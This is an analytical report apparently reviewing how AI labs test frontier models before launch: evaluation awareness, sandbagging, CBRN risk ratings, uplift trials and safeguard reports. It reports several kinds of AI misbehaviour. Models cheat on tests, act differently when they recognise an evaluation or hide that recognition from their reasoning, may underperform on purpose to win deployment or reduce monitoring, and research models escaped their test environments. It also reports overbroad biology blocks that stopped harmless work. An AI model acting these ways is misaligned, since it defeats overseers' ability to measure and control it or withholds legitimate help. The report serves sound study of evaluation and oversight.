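METR's own test was inconclusive, but METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using all the evidence was sensible, but relying partly on results from the company whose model it was checking made METR's check less independent.

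Cheating also varies a great deal between sets of tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, later ran models through 25 scenarios and found cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), so a lab that finds little cheating in one set of tests still has to read the transcripts from the next.

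### Models that recognise tests

More capable models are better at recognising tests because they more easily spot inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that look planted, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test with how often they did so in similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear, that models will behave well in tests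 and badly afterwards. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

Whether the models recognised that they were being tested mattered less than what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). This makes some sense, since a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a malicious instruction has a reason to ignore it.

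Hsu and Arnesen also tested this directly by changing what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, where the test cases and the real cases matched only roughly. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI can use the test to compare models, even if it can't infer the real failure rate from the score.

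Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 showed the more familiar gap, behaving better when told it was being tested. peralice gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did this work in a couple of days, used a single environment for the comparison and called the results very tentative. Still, the OpenAI test made models look worse than they were in use, while an obvious test could make Fable 5.2 look better, so a lab can't correct for test recognition with a standard adjustment.

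Anthropic's measurements suggest the problem is growing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal states during simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This omission is serious because the 43 per cent could include cases where the model became more careful, less careful or just different in some harmless way.

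A lab can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers who examined the internals of an earlier Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions tests therefore gives only the minimum rate at which it recognises them.

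The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic discussed the possibility in its 2026 Risk Report. A person could instruct a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, or the model could do so on its own, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A sandbagged test is especially hard to interpret because the result looks the same as one from a model that lacks the capability.

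OpenAI's framework lists two possible responses to sandbagging. Testers can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and reviewers find signs of deliberate failure in 30 of the other 60. The lab could count those 30 as successes and treat the score as 70. This works only if the model leaves signs that reviewers can find. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep other arguments for its safety conclusions.

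### What outside evaluators had to work with

Outside evaluators face the same problems as a lab's own testers, usually with less access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, which avoided the usual gap between the tested and released versions. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software and answers to a questionnaire. METR's report does not include how many days METR had with the model, so readers can't tell whether more time would have helped with the cheating problem.

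METR focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It could not establish whether future models that seemed better behaved had improved or had only become better at avoiding detection. METR believes that nobody can check this with a conventional test before launch, because doing so requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

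The evaluation also took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

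Apollo Research saw only early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, these recognised tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Outside evaluators generally can't see how people use a model, either. OpenAI acknowledges that much of the most informative evidence comes from private conversations, which labs usually can't share. Outside teams therefore have to invent test cases, which a model can more easily recognise as tests. The deeper-access agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 may help somewhat. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it will be able to study a model during training.

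### What 1,000 clean trials show

After 1,000 independent trials without a failure, an ordinary size for a test, the 3/*n* bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 10 million comparable uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

The lab would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses. A single failure among the original 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent, or 47,000 failures in 10 million uses.

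The same calculation applies to dangerous capabilities, with success and failure swapped. If a model tries to break into a system 1,000 times and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be 0.3 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Testers should therefore consider how many attempts an attacker could make, because a determined attacker can often make more than the testers could.

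Real trials are rarely independent. Testers often run the same task many times, so 1,000 trials might consist of 50 tasks with 20 runs each. If each task produced the same result on every run, the testers would really have only 50 pieces of evidence. The bound would be 6 per cent, or 600,000 failures in 10 million uses. For cases in between, a rule of thumb from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

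*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 95, and the bound is about 3.2 per cent.

Real trials aren't representative, either. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, attributes the gap between tests and deployment partly to limited coverage and unrepresentative cases. If 1 per cent of uses are of a kind that the testers never tried, the trials put no bound on failures in 100,000 of the 10 million uses. People who want to misuse a model make this worse because they look for its weak points, and others can copy any method that works.

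The paper's remedy is to take the opening part of real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model and let the new model continue them. For agents, OpenAI uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses, based on a snapshot of the files and a record of what the tools originally returned. The resulting tasks are much closer to normal use than invented ones, but mistakes in the imitated responses can still reveal the simulation. The conversations also come from people using an older model, so they may not have tried things that only the new one can do.

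OpenAI also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents change the task after each attempt based on the model's response. This can uncover problems far too rare to appear in 1,000 ordinary trials. But because the agents deliberately seek out failures, the number they find can't be used to estimate how often customers will encounter one.

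## How chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk ratings affect a launch

A CBRN rating links a lab's test results to its launch plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post about the latest rewrite of the company's policy, describes this link as an if-then commitment. If a model could help someone create dangerous weapons, the lab should protect it better against misuse and theft.

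These ratings rarely stop a launch. More often, they lead the lab to block some requests from everyone except users it has vetted.

### The rating scales

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level covers people with limited training who want to make a known weapon, and the upper level covers new weapons. Google DeepMind has one level, which it calls a critical capability level.

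| Lab and level | What the model can do | What the lab has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Secure the model during development and have strong safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security strict enough for this level |
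| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain its ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
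| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025 version) | Gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a safety case before general availability |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes classifiers that filter conversations as they happen, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Until February 2026, a model that reached the CBRN-3 threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. The CB-1 threshold has nearly the same wording as CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

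The labs' responses differ most at the highest risk levels. OpenAI would have to stop developing a model that reached Critical in biology until it had worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. It has launched GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, so a Critical rating does not necessarily rule out a release. Anthropic can keep developing and releasing a CB-2 model with wider protections. It also recommends that every developer of such a model protect it well enough that well-resourced groups would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal it, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers do not.

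At both labs, the lower level concerns people with some technical background, not the general public. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example.

OpenAI measures uplift, the help a model gives, against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 comparison assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a lab from comparing each model only with the previous one and finding a small increase every time. But testers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021. If the control group uses today's internet, which is full of AI-generated answers, the trial will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

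OpenAI also uses its biology evaluations as the indicator for chemical capability, because biological weapons could do more harm. But a lab that tested only biology could have underrated Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested that model in 2026, experts rated its help with chemical weapons higher than the median rating for biological ones.

### Nuclear and radiological risks

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI reasons that building a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise. Because the expertise is classified, staff can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

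This argument fits nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI treats the two together but prioritizes research on nuclear risks because it expects them to be much more severe.

OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about these weapons and tests whether they do. If a model turned out to be dangerously capable, the company would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. But its framework sets no threshold, so no rating would automatically hold back a launch.

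Government testers can fill part of this gap. Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA has tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024, using knowledge that Anthropic's staff don't have. To protect secrets, it gives Anthropic only general scores and guidance. The two organisations have also built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or history.

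Anthropic does not publish the NNSA's results. Its system cards show that the testing took place, but not how capable the model was or whether the testers had enough time. Outsiders therefore have to trust both the lab and the government on nuclear risk, whereas they can check some of the lab's reasoning on biological risk.

### How labs gather the evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from knowledge tests, in which evaluators mark a model's answers to a set of questions. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology test that included images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. A score this high can't help rule out danger, but it also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers to make a weapon.

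In longer automated tasks, a model plans a whole process and graders mark the plan against a list of required steps. These tasks are closer to the real danger, but their scores are sensitive to writing style. On one task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 scored by the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks, so Anthropic did not conclude that it was less capable than the earlier model.

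In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and score how much it would help an attacker and whether its plans are feasible. They can follow up on a weak answer and notice a fatal mistake that an automated grader would miss. But their scores are subjective, and few people have the right expertise.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

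These trials are often too small to measure precisely how much a model helps. In a chemical trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. One unusually good or bad chemist among those three could have changed the apparent uplift considerably. In the biological trial, five teams of three developed scenarios with the model's help.

Laboratory studies, in which people do physical work with harmless materials, can show whether a model helps with practical skills that written plans leave out, such as keeping cells alive. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, so it based the model's rating on experts' opinions of them.

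### Proving danger or failing to prove safety

With evidence this weak, the rating often depends on what the lab has to prove. Uncertainty leads to a less restricted launch if the lab strengthens safeguards only when tests show that a model is dangerous, and to a more restricted one if it relaxes safeguards only when tests show that a model is safe.

A simple calculation shows why a lab might act on a small probability. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, *s* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *c* their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

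*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*sL*)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm worth 200 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent. If halting development would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards and prevent no more harm, the lab would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the model is dangerous before halting.

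Nobody knows the real values, but the calculation helps explain why labs readily treat models as having reached the lower level and are more reluctant to declare the upper one. The response at the lower level is mainly filters and security, whereas OpenAI would have to stop work at the upper level.

Too much caution mainly hinders researchers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with broad blocks on biology. In August 2026 it cut these blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking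 behavior*, 2026).

When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the user still gets an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 5. Organisations can also apply for full access to Mythos through a life sciences programme, but vetting takes time and is easier for a large institute than for a student.

Too little caution could lead to many deaths, but such a disaster is unlikely in any one year, so there is little evidence to count. One warning sign came in September 2026, when CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. This shows that some trained people tried to use a model in worrying ways, but not how much it helped them.

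A cautious rating also does no good if the safeguards are off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic found its bioweapon classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold. In the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for ASL-3. It therefore applied the protections as a precaution, without finding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

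The acquisition trial contributed to this decision. The control group, which had no model, scored 25 per cent on average. Participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, 1.7 times the control group's average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, 2.5 times that average. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

The ratio for Opus 4 is imprecise because Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. The ratio would be only 1.3 if the true averages were 38 per cent for the control group and 50 per cent for the Opus 4 group, but 6.3 if they were 12 and 76 per cent. These combinations are extreme, but they show that a trial of this size can give only a rough estimate of the ratio.

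It is also unclear what the scores mean for real attacks. A plan that scores 63 per cent may still lack an essential step, and a group with a good plan may fail in the laboratory, so a score 2.5 times as high does not mean a plan is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Precautionary designations are meant for cases like Opus 4, where Anthropic had reason to worry but could not estimate the danger from this trial.

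OpenAI made its first precautionary designation in biology two months later, for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, research a topic and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the threshold for its High rating. It treated the model as High anyway and launched it on 17 July 2025 with the matching safeguards, including constant monitoring for dangerous biology requests.

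Treating ChatGPT agent as High allowed OpenAI to launch it while the correct rating was still uncertain, rather than hold it back to gather more evidence. The precaution probably added little delay, because staff could start on the safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.

Anthropic now treats its most capable models as CB-1 unless it has compelling evidence not to. It also spends less effort deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of the testers' time, but the public learns less about how dangerous the model is without those safeguards, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way around them.

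### Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without help from AI models from about the time of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. The primary endpoint was completing the whole series, which 5.2 per cent of participants did with AI and 6.6 per cent did without it.

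Those percentages represent four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have led by 6.5 per cent to 5.3. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, enough to nearly double the completion rate.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. The trial would have detected a very large effect, such as half of the AI group finishing, so it is evidence that these models did not make difficult laboratory work easy, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still concern a government.

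Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Even a modest improvement per task could matter over a long process. If someone had to complete four independent tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all four would be about 3.8 times the original. A multiplier of 0.74 would reduce it to about 0.3 times the original, and a multiplier of 2.62 could raise it to as much as 47 times, provided that the original chances were low enough. Real tasks aren't independent, since someone who is good at one is more likely to be good at the next, but the calculation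 shows how quickly uncertainty about single tasks compounds over the whole process.

So the trial neither establishes nor rules out serious uplift. The result is hard to interpret partly because OpenAI has not put a number on "meaningful" help and Anthropic has not put one on "significant" help. Even with a precise result of 1.4, the companies would still have to decide whether that was enough.

The trial also tested mid-2025 models, so a lab can't use it to show that a late-2026 model is safe in the hands of novices. Newer models know more and are better at guiding people through long tasks. The trial involved only novices, so it provides little evidence about the upper thresholds, which concern what expert teams could do.

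### Claude Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had little doubt left about CB-1 but was unsure about CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in defending crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Three specialised in plant diseases, two of them world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

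This result suggests that the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, as CB-2 requires. But only six teams took part, and if all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The 72.5 days was also an estimate, because nobody did the work without AI.

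Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. Its plans were too optimistic, and it sometimes carried them out despite flaws it had already identified. It also failed to account for how small errors add up over a long project. Anthropic added that AI models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of Mythos 5 still took considerable expertise.

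These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. They are less reassuring about a team with its own experts, who could catch the errors. Anthropic accepts this, and believes that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success.

That admission matters because Anthropic had changed the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the launch. The earlier definition of CB-2 focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new one depends on whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

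The new definition is more specific and easier to test. It may also be harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing any of its members. Under the old wording, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 would have made a finding of "not crossed" harder to defend. There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to help the model pass, and it disclosed the change. But changing a threshold just before rating a model that is close to it makes the rating less convincing, and an independent judgement under both definitions would have helped.

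In practice, Anthropic did much of what a CB-2 finding would have required. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that blocked advanced biology requests and passed them to an older model, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities. It made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner and improve their precision later. The blocks it removed in August were partly a result of that choice. A lab that cannot settle a rating in time can launch with more restrictions than it expects to need and loosen them as it learns more.

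Filters do not help against someone who steals the model. Anthropic estimated that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. A CB-2 finding would have drawn attention to this weakness, because Anthropic recommends that the industry use much stronger security at that level. Overall, Anthropic judged that the risk from new weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model.

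Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had not crossed CB-2. A later exercise gives some support for this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that graders estimated teams using Opus 5.5 had produced work that would take 8.4 working days without it, compared with 15 days for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. No report in the exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

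These figures can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, which came from a different scenario. In the later exercise, with Mythos 5.2, the best report came from specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This weakens one conclusion from the earlier exercise, because specialist knowledge still seems to be an advantage on some tasks.

### Critics of the ratings

People who consider the ratings too cautious usually argue that knowing how to make a weapon doesn't mean being able to make one. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, found that past weapons programmes depended heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working together, and often failed without it. If she is right, a model that writes excellent plans may add little to the real danger. The primary endpoint result in Hong and colleagues'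 trial fits this view, as do the mistakes that red-teamers found in Mythos 5's plans.

This is a strong objection to treating a written test as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to precautionary safeguards, because a model can also help with practical problems as they come up, and future models may do this better. It also matters how much harmless work the safeguards block. The large reduction in Fable's biology blocks suggests that the first version blocked a lot of it, so critics were right about the filters even if Anthropic rated the model correctly.

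Other critics worry that the process is too lax, even when they accept the result. In *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but objected that the decision depended on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that a test of designing RNA sequences failed to bring out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Mythos 5 had already matched top human performers on a version of this test, and it improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it more time, more tokens and earlier attempts to learn from.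 The standard version of the test may therefore understate what a patient attacker could get from these models.

The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it had let outsiders examine other risks. Deloitte and other contractors had run some of the tests for Mythos 5, but running a test is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the rating. The reviewers wanted an outside organisation to see the unpublished data, ask questions and publish its own conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. This seems reasonable because the rating depends so heavily on judgement.

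thezvi also agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He thinks that a series of modest improvements could continue until a model is dangerous without any single result forcing Anthropic to say so. Anthropic does set scores in advance for its automated tests, but Mythos 5 passed several of them without reaching CB-2. The exercises with human teams, which counted for more, have no published score that would trigger the threshold. Anthropic could set one before testing its next model, such as a minimum feasibility score for plans by teams without a specialist, and explain its reasons if it then decided to overrule the result.

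## Judging whether safeguards and model behaviour are good enough

A capability rating describes how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. Before launch, a lab also has to judge whether its safeguards reduce that danger enough and whether the model behaves well enough for people to rely on it. OpenAI puts its evidence on safeguards in the Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group reads alongside the Capabilities Report.

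### What goes into a Safeguards Report

OpenAI staff first list the plausible ways a proposed launch could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an efficacy threshold, which is the result the safeguard has to achieve. A report then sets out the evidence, the remaining risk and any notable limitations.

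Suppose a model is rated High in biology. A novice could jailbreak the public chatbot and get help growing a known pathogen. To prevent this, staff might rely on refusal training and a filter, and require that experts fail to get past them in 100 hours of trying. Someone could also steal the model's weights. The filter wouldn't protect against that, so the report also needs evidence about security. Mapping safeguards to routes to harm makes gaps like this easier to see.

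OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability evaluations on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question will score close to zero, but this shows only that it refuses those questions as the testers asked them, and a real attacker would keep trying after the first refusal.

After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can also ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to disrupt the launch as little as possible while still reducing the risk.

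OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. Reuse saves time, but old evidence about a safeguard can become misleading. Attackers may learn to get around it, and each failure matters more when the model is more capable.

### Claims about misuse

OpenAI allows three kinds of claim about malicious users, and each plausible route to harm needs at least one of them.

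- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Evidence includes the success rate of red teams with given resources, the number of jailbreaks found in past launches, and the results of public bounties.
- **Usage monitoring:** the model may sometimes help, but automated systems and staff catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI can measure how many attacks its monitors detect, how quickly staff respond, and how long they take to fix a known jailbreak.
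- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI can check identities, test whether banned users can return, and widen access gradually while watching for abuse.

Monitoring works better against a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks than against someone who needs a single answer, because banning the user afterwards doesn't take the answer back. Trusted access relies on vetting, which can fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

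Labs usually combine safeguards, but the benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose refusal training misses 5 per cent of attacks, a filter misses 2 per cent and monitoring misses 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 of attacks, or one in 10,000. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the other two, all three miss one in 50. A Safeguards Report therefore needs tests of the whole system as well as each part.

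### Claims about a misaligned model

A model could also cause severe harm by itself, without a malicious user. OpenAI lists five claims that could address this:

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself | Give it long tasks without human direction |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | Have red-teamers build situations that tempt it to do harm |
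| Instruction alignment | The model reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm | Study large-scale use in realistic settings |
| System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Have red-teamers train or imitate a hostile agent |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Test whether it can break through weaker versions of the controls |

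A lab can no longer make the first claim about a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit security holes without human direction. The two alignment claims are also hard to rely on alone. OpenAI cites trying to escape a container as an example of evidence against instruction alignment, and its research models escaped their test environments in July and September 2026. Those models were not released products, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the July models to test their cyber abilities. Even so, the incidents are a good reason to put more weight on oversight and architecture, which don't depend on the model being aligned.

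### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently minimize". A simplified calculation shows what such a number would involve. For one route to harm, the expected number of severe events per year is

*N* × *f* × *h*

where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *f* is the share that get past the safeguards, and *h* is the chance that an attempt causes severe harm once it has got past them. If 1,000 people try each year, the safeguards fail against 1 per cent of them, and one in 10,000 of those who get through succeeds, the result is 0.001, or one severe event every thousand years. The lab would then have to add up all the routes and decide whether the total was acceptable.

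Other industries set such limits. Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But engineers have extensive data on how aircraft parts fail, and nobody has good data on *N* or *h* for AI misuse. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Staff under pressure to launch could also adjust their guesses until the total fell below the limit.

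These are good reasons not to treat a single risk figure as decisive, but without one, two members of the Safety Advisory Group could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the launch, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the group had become more lenient since the last model. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing the efficacy threshold it already sets for each safeguard, since it can measure a safeguard's efficacy more directly than total risk.

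The standard also depends partly on what other developers release. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a launch, it considers the baseline risk from comparable models already released by other developers. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Safeguards that were once insufficient could therefore become sufficient without being improved.

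Anthropic has also used words rather than numbers, but some of its wording has been more specific. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Testers still had to interpret "highly unlikely", but they knew what kind of attacker to imitate and what counted as success. The policy was vaguer about misaligned models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the most relevant risks to "acceptable levels".

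The Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under the third version make it easier to weigh several risks together, but judging whether a particular filter was good enough still requires the test results for that filter.

### How long safeguards hold against red teams

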